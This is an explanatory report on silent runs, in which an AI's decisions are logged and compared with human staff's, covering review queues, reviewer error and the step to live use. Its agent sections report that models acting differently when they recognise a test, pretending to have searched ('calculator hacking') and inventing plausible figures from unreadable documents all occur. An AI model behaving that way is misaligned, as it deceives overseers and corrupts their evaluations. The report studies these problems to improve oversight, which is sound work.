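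A team can use the AI's confidence as a measure of risk when ranking disagreements for review, but the right order depends on whether it is looking for human or AI errors. When a confident AI disagrees with a doctor, a human error is more likely, which is why PRAIM limited its alerts to the roughly 1.5% of mammograms that its AI rated most suspicious. A team looking for AI errors would start with the least confident proposals. This finds more errors per hour but leaves the AI's confident mistakes until last, and those may be the hardest to catch in live use.

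Two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed humans to review 39.2% of its work, while the second needed them to review 29.6%. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to pick out.

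### Reviewing one direction of disagreement

Another option is to review only the cases where the AI found a problem and the human didn't, or only the reverse. Either choice would leave out the other kind of disagreement. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on a British trial that analysed 93,326 X-rays from five hospital trusts. The AI's findings differed from the human report on 28,261 of them (30.3%), even though the people writing the reports could see the AI's output.

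The trusts reviewed 26,505 of these. They capped reviews in the less serious categories, for instance at 1,000 for an enlarged heart, which left 1,756 X-rays unreviewed. At 10 minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 4,400 hours, though reviewers dismissed most of the AI's false alarms quickly. They found something that needed action on 4,994 X-rays, or 18.8% of those reviewed. The trial's abstract gives 6,750, but that includes the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. A finding that needed action doesn't always mean the original report was wrong. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the people who wrote the reports, and had not finished counting them.

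The trial also recorded who later turned out to have lung cancer.

| Original report | AI | Lung cancers | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The report was normal for 86 of these patients. A queue of X-rays that only the AI had called abnormal would have included 53 of them, or 62%, but none of the 55 patients whose X-rays the AI had called normal. A queue of X-rays that only the report had called abnormal would have included 22 of those 55, or 40%. These figures are only a rough guide to coverage, since "abnormal" could refer to something other than the cancer, and some of the cancers may not have been visible yet.

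### Repeated causes and new kinds of disagreement

When many disagreements have the same cause, reviewers can settle them together. At Massachusetts General Hospital, the AI and radiologists differed on 84% of chest CT scans. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues list size as the only difference on 111 of the 546 scans. Reviewers could have checked a sample of these and then agreed on how large a difference in size should count.

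Sometimes the shared cause is a fault in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminded doctors to check a new patient's list of home medicines. It fired whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Fixing the design once is better than having someone judge every alert.

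Grouping disagreements reduces coverage if a group contains errors of another kind. Suppose a group has 300 disagreements that appear to be harmless substitutions of one drug for another, but 6 of them are dangerous. If reviewers open 30 at random, they have about an even chance of seeing none of the 6. Groups that involve dangerous drugs therefore need larger samples.

Reviewers can also put unfamiliar disagreements first. Once they have accepted 40 swaps of nafcillin for oxacillin, they are unlikely to learn much from another, but a pair of drugs they have never compared may reveal a new problem. This ordering finds more kinds of error, but it can find fewer errors in total, because a common mistake drops down the queue after its first few appearances. This also makes the results unsuitable for estimating how often each mistake occurs.

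### Pointing reviewers to the difference

Organisations can also save time by reducing the work on each case. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main American food benefit programme. A statistical model can rank households by the risk of a payment error, but the ranking doesn't show the reviewer where to look. An AI that reads the file can flag a particular discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip.

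Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking one part of a file takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there, while checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. Under these assumptions, reviewing by risk alone costs about seven times as much as combining the flags with the risk scores. The result depends on how well the AI works, and Chohlas-Wood simply assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. The AI also could not flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

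A silent run already shows reviewers where the two actions differ, but helping reviewers find errors faster doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that listed an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

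### Predicting disagreement in Vietnam

The AI in the Vietnamese study by Sanchez and colleagues looked for about 20 findings on each chest X-ray. The paper's text gives an average disagreement rate of 6.5%, but the rates in its table average 5.3%. In the same table, 6.5% is the average share of patients with each finding, so the text may give that figure by mistake.

The rate varied widely by finding. It was 1.7% for fractures, 11.8% for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and 26.6% for whether the X-ray was normal. Even a low average rate can mean a lot of work when the AI checks for many findings. Added up across all findings, the rates imply about one disagreement per patient.

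Sanchez and colleagues proposed using a second model to predict where the radiologist would disagree with the AI. If this model predicted disagreement about an urgent finding, the radiologist would have to answer yes or no. If it predicted agreement, the software would automatically include the finding in the report or leave it out, depending on whether the AI had found it. A second radiologist would review some of the remaining disagreements about urgent findings.

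In a simulation on records from 9,775 patients, this reduced the radiologists' work by 4.8%. The simulation assumed that the second model would predict 80% of disagreements and wrongly flag 3% of agreements, and that 5% of urgent disagreements would get a second reading. When the model wrongly flagged 10% of agreements, the work rose by 12%. Disagreements are rare, so at that 10% rate false alarms would outnumber correct predictions by about two to one.

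The saving is hypothetical because the team did not build the second model but simulated its predictions with weighted coin flips. It also assumed how long each step would take, for instance that an urgent finding with a predicted disagreement needs four times as much attention as one the software leaves out. Radiologists could see the AI's output, so the data were not from a silent run, and one radiologist had labelled more than 99% of the X-rays. The scheme would also reduce scrutiny of expected agreements, where shared errors occur.

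### When to ask a person

Predicted disagreement can be a poor guide to where human judgement is most useful. *When Should Humans Step In* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality. The researchers then added human judgements on a few aspects and used these with the model's scores to predict the paper's average reviewer score, on a scale of 1 to 10.

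One rule asked for human judgement on the aspects where it predicted the largest gap between the AI and the reviewers. The best rule used a different measure:

value of asking = relevance² × variation in human judgement that the AI's scores don't predict

Relevance is how strongly that unpredicted part of the human judgement affects the final score. Suppose the AI always rates clarity much higher than people do, by the same amount. Anyone can correct for that gap without asking a reviewer. But if the AI gives nearly every paper the same mark for originality while reviewers' marks vary widely, only a person can say which papers are original.

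With two human judgements per paper, the disagreement rule did little better than choosing aspects at random, and its predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.14 points more than the best rule's. Ranking by relevance alone was significantly worse than random in 11 of 18 set-ups, because an aspect can matter a lot but hardly vary between papers. With three judgements, the best rule came within 0.013 points of using human judgements on all ten aspects. It always chose originality, significance and whether the evidence supported the claims, so a fixed list of those three did equally well.

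The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check such aspects and fully review a random sample of cases. They don't claim that the method saves time, since a reviewer may still have to read the whole paper. A language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews.

In a silent run, unlike in this study, the disagreements are already known, and reviewers choose between cases rather than between aspects of one case. The same reasoning still applies to a constant difference, such as ChatGPT's higher starting doses of insulin, which reviewers need to judge only once.

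### When real errors are rare

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise an error when they open the case, but reviewers often miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of several students did not help, because most individual judgements of the cancerous cells were wrong.

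About 10% of the improved AI's disagreements contain an AI error. If reviewers missed half of these errors, they would find about 78 of the 160, and each one found would take about three and a half hours of review instead of 104 minutes. Specialists would probably do better than students, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a second or third reviewer will catch what the first one misses.

Epping and colleagues then tested some remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling app. Only 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in practice images, for which it revealed the right answer afterwards. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of yes or no also helped. When 20% of the practice images showed cancerous cells, a vote of nine people missed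 about 28% of the cases. Averaging nine people's probabilities, and correcting them statistically using the practice images, reduced this to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the images without cancerous cells.

A hospital could do something similar by mixing past cases with known verdicts into the queue and telling reviewers the answer after each one. The hospital could also use these cases to measure reviewers' accuracy, which matters because poor review can make results worse. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental AI was right in 92.7% of cases without review. Passing its doubtful cases to a reviewer lowered overall accuracy to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time, and raised it to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time.

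### Long sessions and heavy workloads

The largest study of reviewer fatigue in practice found that reviewers did not miss more as a session went on, though many people expect them to. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts as they read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not fall across 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

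These experts made short decisions, set their own pace and chose when to rest, so their results may not apply to someone who has to finish 40 ten-minute chart reviews by the end of the day. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites evidence that radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. Speed and long shifts may therefore cause more errors than the number of cases alone.

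The mammogram readers became less willing to recall women as they went on. Reviewers of disagreements might similarly become less willing to call an action wrong. If they always review the AI's most confident proposals first, a change in their standards could be mistaken for a difference between confident and unconfident proposals. Shuffling the chosen cases before each session prevents this mistake.

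### Ignored alerts

Hospitals already deal with queues made up mostly of false leads, because prescribing software constantly warns doctors about possible problems. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a median override rate of 87% for warnings about drug interactions. At a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, doctors overrode even 88.2% of the 38,409 warnings classed as very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

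Doctors who get more alerts seem to ignore more of them. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers with more than 20 kidney-related alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the others. The two groups may have treated different kinds of patients, so the number of alerts might not explain the difference.

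Doctors are often right to override an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. For example, the doctor may already know about a drug interaction and be monitoring the patient for it.

Sending fewer, better alerts can help. One American medical centre had been sending doctors an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Stricter criteria cut the number by 75%, and doctors accepted the new alerts more readily. A narrow alert can also keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down these drugs. Doctors accepted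 63% of 2,361 warnings, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024.

A reviewer who marks 95% of disagreements as acceptable, like a doctor who overrides 95% of alerts, may be right about nearly all of them or may have stopped reading carefully. The precision figure doesn't show which, so the test is how many planted cases with known errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 18 of 20, the disagreements are probably harmless, and the hospital should narrow its rule. If the reviewer catches only 8, the hospital should shorten the queue or change how people review it before trusting any of the verdicts.

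## Silent runs of agents built on language models

Most of the AIs described so far made one proposal per case, such as a drug or a diagnosis. An agent built on a language model chooses a series of actions to complete a task. Often the action is a call to a tool, which is a program that searches a database, changes a record or sends a message. The agent reads the tool's response before choosing its next action.

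Once a silently running agent proposes a different action from the one the human took, the log no longer shows what the agent would have encountered next. Suppose a customer tells a parcel company that a vase arrived broken. The human operator opens the order, refunds £40 and closes the chat. An agent running silently on the same case also opens the order, but then proposes asking the customer for a photo. The operator never asked for one, so the log can't show what the photo would have looked like or whether the agent would have paid the same refund.

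### Blocking the agent's writes

During a silent run, an agent can usually read live records, but it must not change them. The organisers should sort its tools by what they do rather than by name, because some tools that appear only to read data have side effects. Opening a ticket may lock it for the operator, and a web search can send a customer's details to another company.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, runs agents that do routine work on software projects, such as sorting bug reports. By default the agents have read-only access, and separate software carries out any change they request. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting that makes this software preview each change, including the full text and labels, instead of carrying it out. A team can also apply the setting to only some kinds of change, for example previewing code changes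 while comments are posted as normal. A silent run would require applying it to every kind of change and hiding the previews from the people whose decisions are compared with the agent's.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* uses "shadow evaluation" differently, to mean letting the agent make real writes to a test copy of the project. This shows whether the writes work technically, for instance whether the permissions are right and whether two runs create duplicates. Staged mode is closer to a silent run because it shows what the agent would do, but neither method compares the agent's action with a person's. GitHub advises teams that add this comparison to save the agent's prediction when it is made and to record who made each later change. Without that record, a team could mistake another program's relabeling of a bug report for a human's action.

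When a silent run blocks an agent's write, the agent still needs a response. If a refund tool returns an error, the agent may try again or apologise to the customer, which it would not do in live use. If the tool reports success, later reads must also show the refund, or the agent may try to issue it again. Organisers can avoid this by asking the agent for one step at a time, or try to simulate the responses.

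### Asking for one step at a time

In a next-step comparison, the organisers show the agent each state the human reached and ask what it would do next. They log its proposal, then move it to the state that followed the human's action, even if it proposed something else. In the vase case, they would record the agent's proposal to request a photo as a disagreement, and the agent would next see an order with the refund already paid.

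Comparing the agent's proposed action with the operator's actual action at each step needs no simulation, and reviewers can see exactly which step differed. However, the operator's earlier steps help the agent. Once the operator has opened the refund page, the agent can easily guess that a refund comes next, even if it would never have found that page by itself.

The comparison also never tests the agent in situations its own mistakes create. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of steps when it starts from a state that a competent human reached. Over a 20-step task, a next-step comparison would find 0.2 errors on average. If the agent worked alone and never recovered from its first error, about 2 of the 20 steps would be wrong on average.

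Researchers in imitation learning, which trains AIs to copy people, have long known about this problem. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues explain in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) that small errors lead the AI into states that the training data doesn't cover, where it makes more errors. DAgger, a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, lets the AI act and asks an expert what they would have done in each state it reaches. The AI then trains on those answers too. A next-step silent run does the reverse by asking the AI what it would do in the states the expert reaches.

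DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time. In 2016, Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed a variant for self-driving cars called SafeDAgger. A second model predicts when the AI's action would differ too much from the expert's, and the expert takes over only in those cases.

### Letting the agent run on in a simulation

A simulated environment lets the agent follow its own plan to the end, so its mistakes can build on each other as they would in live use. But someone has to invent everything the human's log doesn't contain, such as the customer's photo.

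The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed conversations with an earlier model to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They faced the same technical problem, although they were not comparing the AI with people. In their main method, a next-step design, they kept each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write only the next response.

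The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, and less from using conversations that an earlier model had shaped. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for testing an agent on states that someone else reached, but two versions of GPT probably behave more alike than an agent and a human operator do.

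Williams and colleagues then tried simulating tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model played the part of the tools. To measure realism, they showed another model a real continuation of the work and a simulated one, and asked which was real. With no extra help for the simulator, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator four aids:

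- the record of the original run
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing.

A realistic simulated response can still be wrong. Simulated photos of a smashed vase and a scratched vase look equally plausible, but the agent might pay a refund for only one of them. The simulator and the judge were both built on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed some of the simulator's mistakes. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as it does after a serious disagreement. Reviewers should therefore check whether a later difference depended on a simulated response, and count those cases separately.

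### Whether the agent would do the same live

A silent run is informative only if the agent proposes what it would do in live use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. An agent that recognises a silent run may avoid a shortcut it would take in live use, and the run will then find too few AI errors.

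Real cases give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than artificial tests do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of several records of its own work came from ordinary use or from a test.

| Source of the record | Share that GPT-5.2 labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations with a new response | 5.12% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% |

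The format often gave the conventional tests away, for example because they asked exam-style questions.

These results measure only whether GPT-5.2 could spot a test when asked, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed one while working. Remarks about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of the records from tests for scheming. A model could still notice a test without writing that down.

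The replayed conversations were also chats in which the model wrote a single response. An agent whose refund request returns "write skipped" has a much clearer clue that the run isn't live. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a design that may help, in which a write request returns an identifier confirming only that the system has recorded the request, not that the write succeeded. If the agent gets the same reply in live use and in a staged run, it can't tell from the reply which one it is in.

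To test whether an agent acts differently when tool responses mention a preview, organisers could replay a few hundred cases with and without the mention. They should run the version without it twice, because the same agent can give different answers by chance. If the number of refunds the agent proposes differs noticeably more between the two versions than between the two identical runs, the mention is changing its behaviour.

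### Comparing only the final results

The organisers can also compare only the agent's and the human's final results, such as the size of the refund, and ignore the steps that led to them. Harmless differences in the steps then don't count, and reviewers compare only one pair of results per case.

This works best when the agent can finish the task by reading alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports for engineers, but can't change the software. A team could compare its reports with the engineers' findings without simulating anything. But in the vase case, the agent can't decide on a refund until it sees the photo, so comparing final results would require a simulation.

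The main risk is that a correct result can hide harmful steps. The agent might open another customer's account along the way, or invent a figure that happens to be right. When the results differ, the reviewer has to search through all the steps to find where the difference began.

For most organisations, next-step comparison is the best place to start, because every proposal responds to a real situation. They can then run a smaller sample in a simulation to see whether the agent's errors build up. Comparing final results is enough by itself only if the steps the agent takes to reach them can do no harm.

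### Counting disagreements over many steps

A high rate of agreement per step can still leave a large share of runs with a disagreement. Suppose an agent agrees with the human on 97% of steps, each task has 20 steps, and agreement on one step is independent of agreement on the others. The share of runs with no disagreement is then:

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

Only 3% of steps differ, but 46% of runs contain at least one disagreement. If a company handles 10,000 such tasks and sends every run with a disagreement to reviewers, they will receive about 4,600.

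Shorter runs reduce the problem. In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in. At 97% agreement per step, about 74% of 10-step runs would contain no disagreement.

Agreement is unlikely to be independent from step to step, because disagreements tend to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose the agent agrees on 99% of steps in nine-tenths of the tasks and on 79% in the rest. The average is still 97%, but about 74% of 20-step runs now contain no disagreement. Two agents with the same average agreement per step can therefore create very different amounts of work for reviewers.

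Many differences between the agent's steps and the operator's are harmless. If the agent checks the delivery address before the order history and the operator does the reverse, a rule that compares the steps in order counts two disagreements. Comparing only which steps each side took avoids this, but it misses whether identity was checked before or after a refund. The organisers should list in advance the few steps whose order matters.

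Anyone comparing an agent's actions with a person's also has to decide how finely to divide the work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data or designing a web page. The recordings averaged 981 actions for people and 34 for agents, partly because a person types a phrase at a time while an agent can write a whole file at once. The researchers used a language model to group the actions into broader steps and match them, then checked the matches by hand.

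At this level, people and agents shared 83.0% of steps, close to the 84.0% shared by two people working without AI. The shared steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time, so harmless reordering seems rare when the steps are broad. At the next level of detail, the agents matched only 34.9% of people's steps when the people used programming tools, and 7.1% when they didn't.

The agents succeeded at the tasks far less often than the people did, though newer agents would probably do better. The broad steps also hid serious errors. One agent could not read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. A list of broad steps would show that both the person and the agent had extracted the data, so reviewers would have to compare the numbers themselves to find the error.

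### A customer support agent trained on operators' work

Borovkov and colleagues describe a customer support system that the company T-Tech has fully deployed. It reads the last 30 chat messages and a structured record of the operator's screen, then predicts the next action, such as clicking a button, sending a message or closing the chat. The team introduced it in stages.

| Stage | Who acts | Comparison with a human's action |
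|---|---|---|
| Logging | Operators work as usual | No proposals yet, but the logs supply human actions for training |
| Copilot | The model takes minor steps, and operators accept or correct the critical ones | Yes, but operators see the suggestion first |
| Calibration | The model also takes critical steps that pass a check, and an operator reviews the end of each session | Only where an operator takes over or corrects the work |
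| Automation | The model can complete whole sessions, and hands uncertain steps to an operator | None for the steps it completes |

No stage was a silent run, but the team came closest in a test on past sessions, where they compared the model's next step with the one in the log. The trained model chose the same tool as the operator in 79.15% of cases and the same action in full detail in 65.48%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model, matched the action in full detail in only 32.93%. But the test sessions came from the copilot and automation stages, so some logged actions may have reflected a model's earlier suggestions.

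The copilot stage provides better evidence about what disagreements mean. Operators accepted 91.7% of suggestions to transfer a chat, but 50.8% of suggested messages. Over four days they rejected 9,370 suggestions, which the team sorted into seven groups using simple rules. Annotators examined 100 from each group, and the team used their findings to estimate the reasons for all the rejections.

| Reason for the rejection | Share |
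|---|---|
| The model made an error | 43.2% |
| The suggestion was acceptable | 37.2% |
| The model lacked information or an ability, such as seeing a photo or making a call | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

The acceptable suggestions included messages that the operator only softened, and cases where the operator did an optional check first. If the same share of differences were harmless in the 20-step example, about 32% of runs would contain a difference that might matter, instead of 46%. A silent run would probably produce more harmless differences than this, because an operator who sees an acceptable message will often accept it, but would have written a different one without the suggestion.

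Borovkov and colleagues point out that when a proposed action is rejected, their logs don't show what the model would have done next, so a reviewer can't tell whether it would have corrected its own mistake.

The corrections were still useful for training, much as in DAgger. The team added 40,000 of them to 170,000 ordinary examples. Accuracy on a separate set of rejected cases rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed.

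To decide when the system should defer to an operator, the team trained a second model, which they call a critic, on the accepted and rejected suggestions. For a situation s and a proposed action a, it gives a score c(s, a) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely an operator is to accept the action. The system carries out the action only if:

c(s, a) ≥ τ

If a critical action does not pass the threshold τ, the agent hands control to the operator. Critical actions are those that affect the customer, such as sending a message or ending the chat. Less important steps can skip the check. The team chooses τ so that operators would accept a target share, for example 90%, of the critical actions that pass.

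The critic plays much the same role as the second model in SafeDAgger. It predicts whether a person would object, not whether the action is wrong, so it may hold back good messages that operators like to reword and let through mistakes that operators usually accept.

Borovkov and colleagues then tested the system on live customers, with about 15,500 in each of two groups over seven days. Operators spent an average of 227 seconds per customer without the AI and 139 seconds with it, or 39% less. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Trained evaluators scored random samples of chats and found no significant difference in quality. In another test, letting the system finish sessions without an operator's confirmation cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds, which is a 20% reduction, although the paper reports 25%.

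These live tests compared groups of customers, so no case had both a proposed and an actual action. They are good evidence that the system saved time, but they can't show which cases it got wrong. An average quality score could also stay the same despite a few serious errors.

### Shadow, trial and production modes

Some developers want to build stages like these into the software that people and agents share. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording the work they do together. The draft has three modes. In shadow mode, the system records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, it can deliver the output, but a person reviews every result. In production mode, each organisation decides how much to review.

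Shadow mode meets the main condition for a silent run, but it is useful for oversight only if the organisation also records what a person did on the same task. Trial mode is more like T-Tech's copilot, because the reviewer sees the agent's answer first. CHAP records whether a reviewer refined or replaced the agent's decision, which would help separate changes of wording from real disagreements.

The draft lists agreement with human decisions among the evidence to consider before moving an agent to the next mode. Its sample rule for that move checks how often people overrode or rejected the agent's work, along with incidents and a few other measures, but not agreement. In shadow mode, the draft's sample review policy only records the output, so there would be no overrides or rejections to count. An agent could pass the override and rejection checks without anyone having compared its decisions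 with a person's, although the rule also requires human approval.

### Published comparisons with human operators

Few silent runs of language-model agents alongside human operators seem to have been published, although companies may do them without reporting the results. Advice to try silent runs is easier to find. For example, in *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) recommend shadow mode to small and medium-sized companies, but they did no field study. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 39% of teams with deployed agents had compared them with existing software or human work, but the survey doesn't show how many of these teams used the same live cases for both or hid the agent's output.

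*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the closest published examples, an agent at a large logistics carrier that approves or rejects appeals about liability for damaged parcels. Human auditors still reviewed every case, so the researchers could compare the two decisions. On three sets of cases, 3,349 in total, the agent matched the auditors 76.8% to 79.6% of the time.

That is only slightly better than approving every case, which would have matched the auditors 74.6% to 76.6% of the time. The published figures imply that the agent rejected fewer than half of the cases the auditors rejected, and those missed rejections matter more to an overseer than the overall agreement.

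The final version also made no calls to a language model while running. The team had refined a set of written rules by studying the agent's errors, then turned the rules into ordinary code. An earlier version that used a language model for every case matched the auditors 72.7% of the time on the one set where the team reports a result, less often than approving every case would have.

It is unclear whether the auditors saw the agent's answers before they decided. Some of the team's rules also relied on reviewers' comments, including a "C:" prefix that signalled approval. If the auditors wrote those comments while deciding the same cases, the agent was partly reading their answers. Saving a copy of each case before the auditor opened it would have prevented this.

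## Moving from a silent run to live use

A good silent run justifies showing the AI's output to some staff under supervision, but not assuming that patients will do better. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that a hospital can use silent deployment to learn how accurate an AI is locally, whether it does worse for some groups of patients, and how many alerts it would send. Whether patients benefit depends on what people do with the output, which nobody sees during a silent run. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) make the same point about pathology in *High Time for Pathology AI*, and add that a silent run can't show whether the AI would save pathologists time.

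Silent results are still a better basis for the decision than tests on old records. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models that made predictions about laboratory tests. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data, possibly because some information that seemed available in the old records was missing when the models had to make live predictions. The researchers recommend basing the final decision on the silent trial's results.

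### Why agreement is a poor test

A high rate of agreement with staff is not enough to justify going live, because an AI can raise that rate by copying people's mistakes. In the invented hospital, the first AI agrees with the doctors on 81% of 10,000 prescriptions and makes 500 errors. If the supplier retrains it on the doctors' own prescriptions and it then also repeats all 800 errors that only the doctors had made, agreement rises to 89%, but the AI's errors rise to 1,300. A rule requiring 85% agreement would therefore approve only the retrained AI, even though it makes more errors.

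A high rate also means little when one action is nearly always right, as with the parcel appeals, most of which the auditors approved.

### What to require instead

The decision to go live should depend on the AI's error rate after adjudication, estimated from both the disagreements and an audit of the agreements. The organisers should set a limit for each level of severity before the run starts. A hospital might accept minor errors in 3% of cases but serious ones in only 0.1%. The doctors' error rate on the same cases is a useful comparison, since a limit that the doctors would exceed may be unreasonable.

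An overall error rate can hide a problem in a small group. If children make up 5% of patients, an AI that is wrong about 12% of them could still have an overall error rate of 3%. The organisers should therefore name the important groups in advance and check that each contains enough cases.

The error rate should also stay steady over time. The Toronto kidney model kept its accuracy in a second silent run on new patients, which is more reassuring than a single good result. If the supplier updates the AI after the run, the hospital needs new evidence about the updated version.

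Serious errors are often too rare to appear in a short run at all. If the AI makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a spotless run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*, the rule of thumb also used in the audit of agreements. If reviewers check 3,000 cases in full and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. A hospital that writes 100,000 prescriptions a year could then expect up to 100 serious AI errors a year. A single serious error in the 3,000 cases raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 cases with no serious error.

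The rule applies only to cases that someone has reviewed. If reviewers open the 570 disagreements among 3,000 cases and find nothing serious, the other 2,430 may contain serious shared errors. Reviewing all 3,000 would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. If reviewers recognise only half of the serious errors they see, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If only 150 of the patients are children, the limit for children is 2%.

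Most hospitals cannot show before going live that serious errors are very rare. They can start with decisions where a mistake is easy to reverse, leave the final decision to a person, and keep counting errors. Giving the AI to a randomly chosen half of the staff first also creates a comparison group, which the hospital needs to find out whether the AI helps.

### How the signal weakens

Once doctors can see the AI's proposal, they may agree with it because they have read it. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that close agreement in live use may mean that people rely on the AI appropriately or too much.

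Suppose the invented hospital shows its doctors the first AI's proposals. Also suppose that in half of the cases where the doctors would have chosen differently, they switch to the AI's choice, whether or not it is right.

| | Silent run | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 81% | 90.5% |
| Disagreements | 1,900 | 950 |
| AI errors | 500 | 500 |
| AI errors that appear as disagreements | 400 | 200 |
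| Precision for AI errors | 21% | 21% |
| Coverage of AI errors | 80% | 40% |
| Doctors' errors | 1,000 | 750 |

Patients are better off, because the doctors drop 400 of their own mistakes and adopt only 150 of the AI's. But the overseer now misses 300 of the AI's 500 errors instead of 100. Precision hasn't changed, so nothing in the review queue would show that more errors are being missed. A manager could easily take the rise in agreement as a sign that the AI had improved.

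Outcomes also become harder to interpret. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which predicts a patient's risk of heart disease over ten years. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which lower that risk. If the patient then stays healthy, the score looks like a false alarm even though it was correct.

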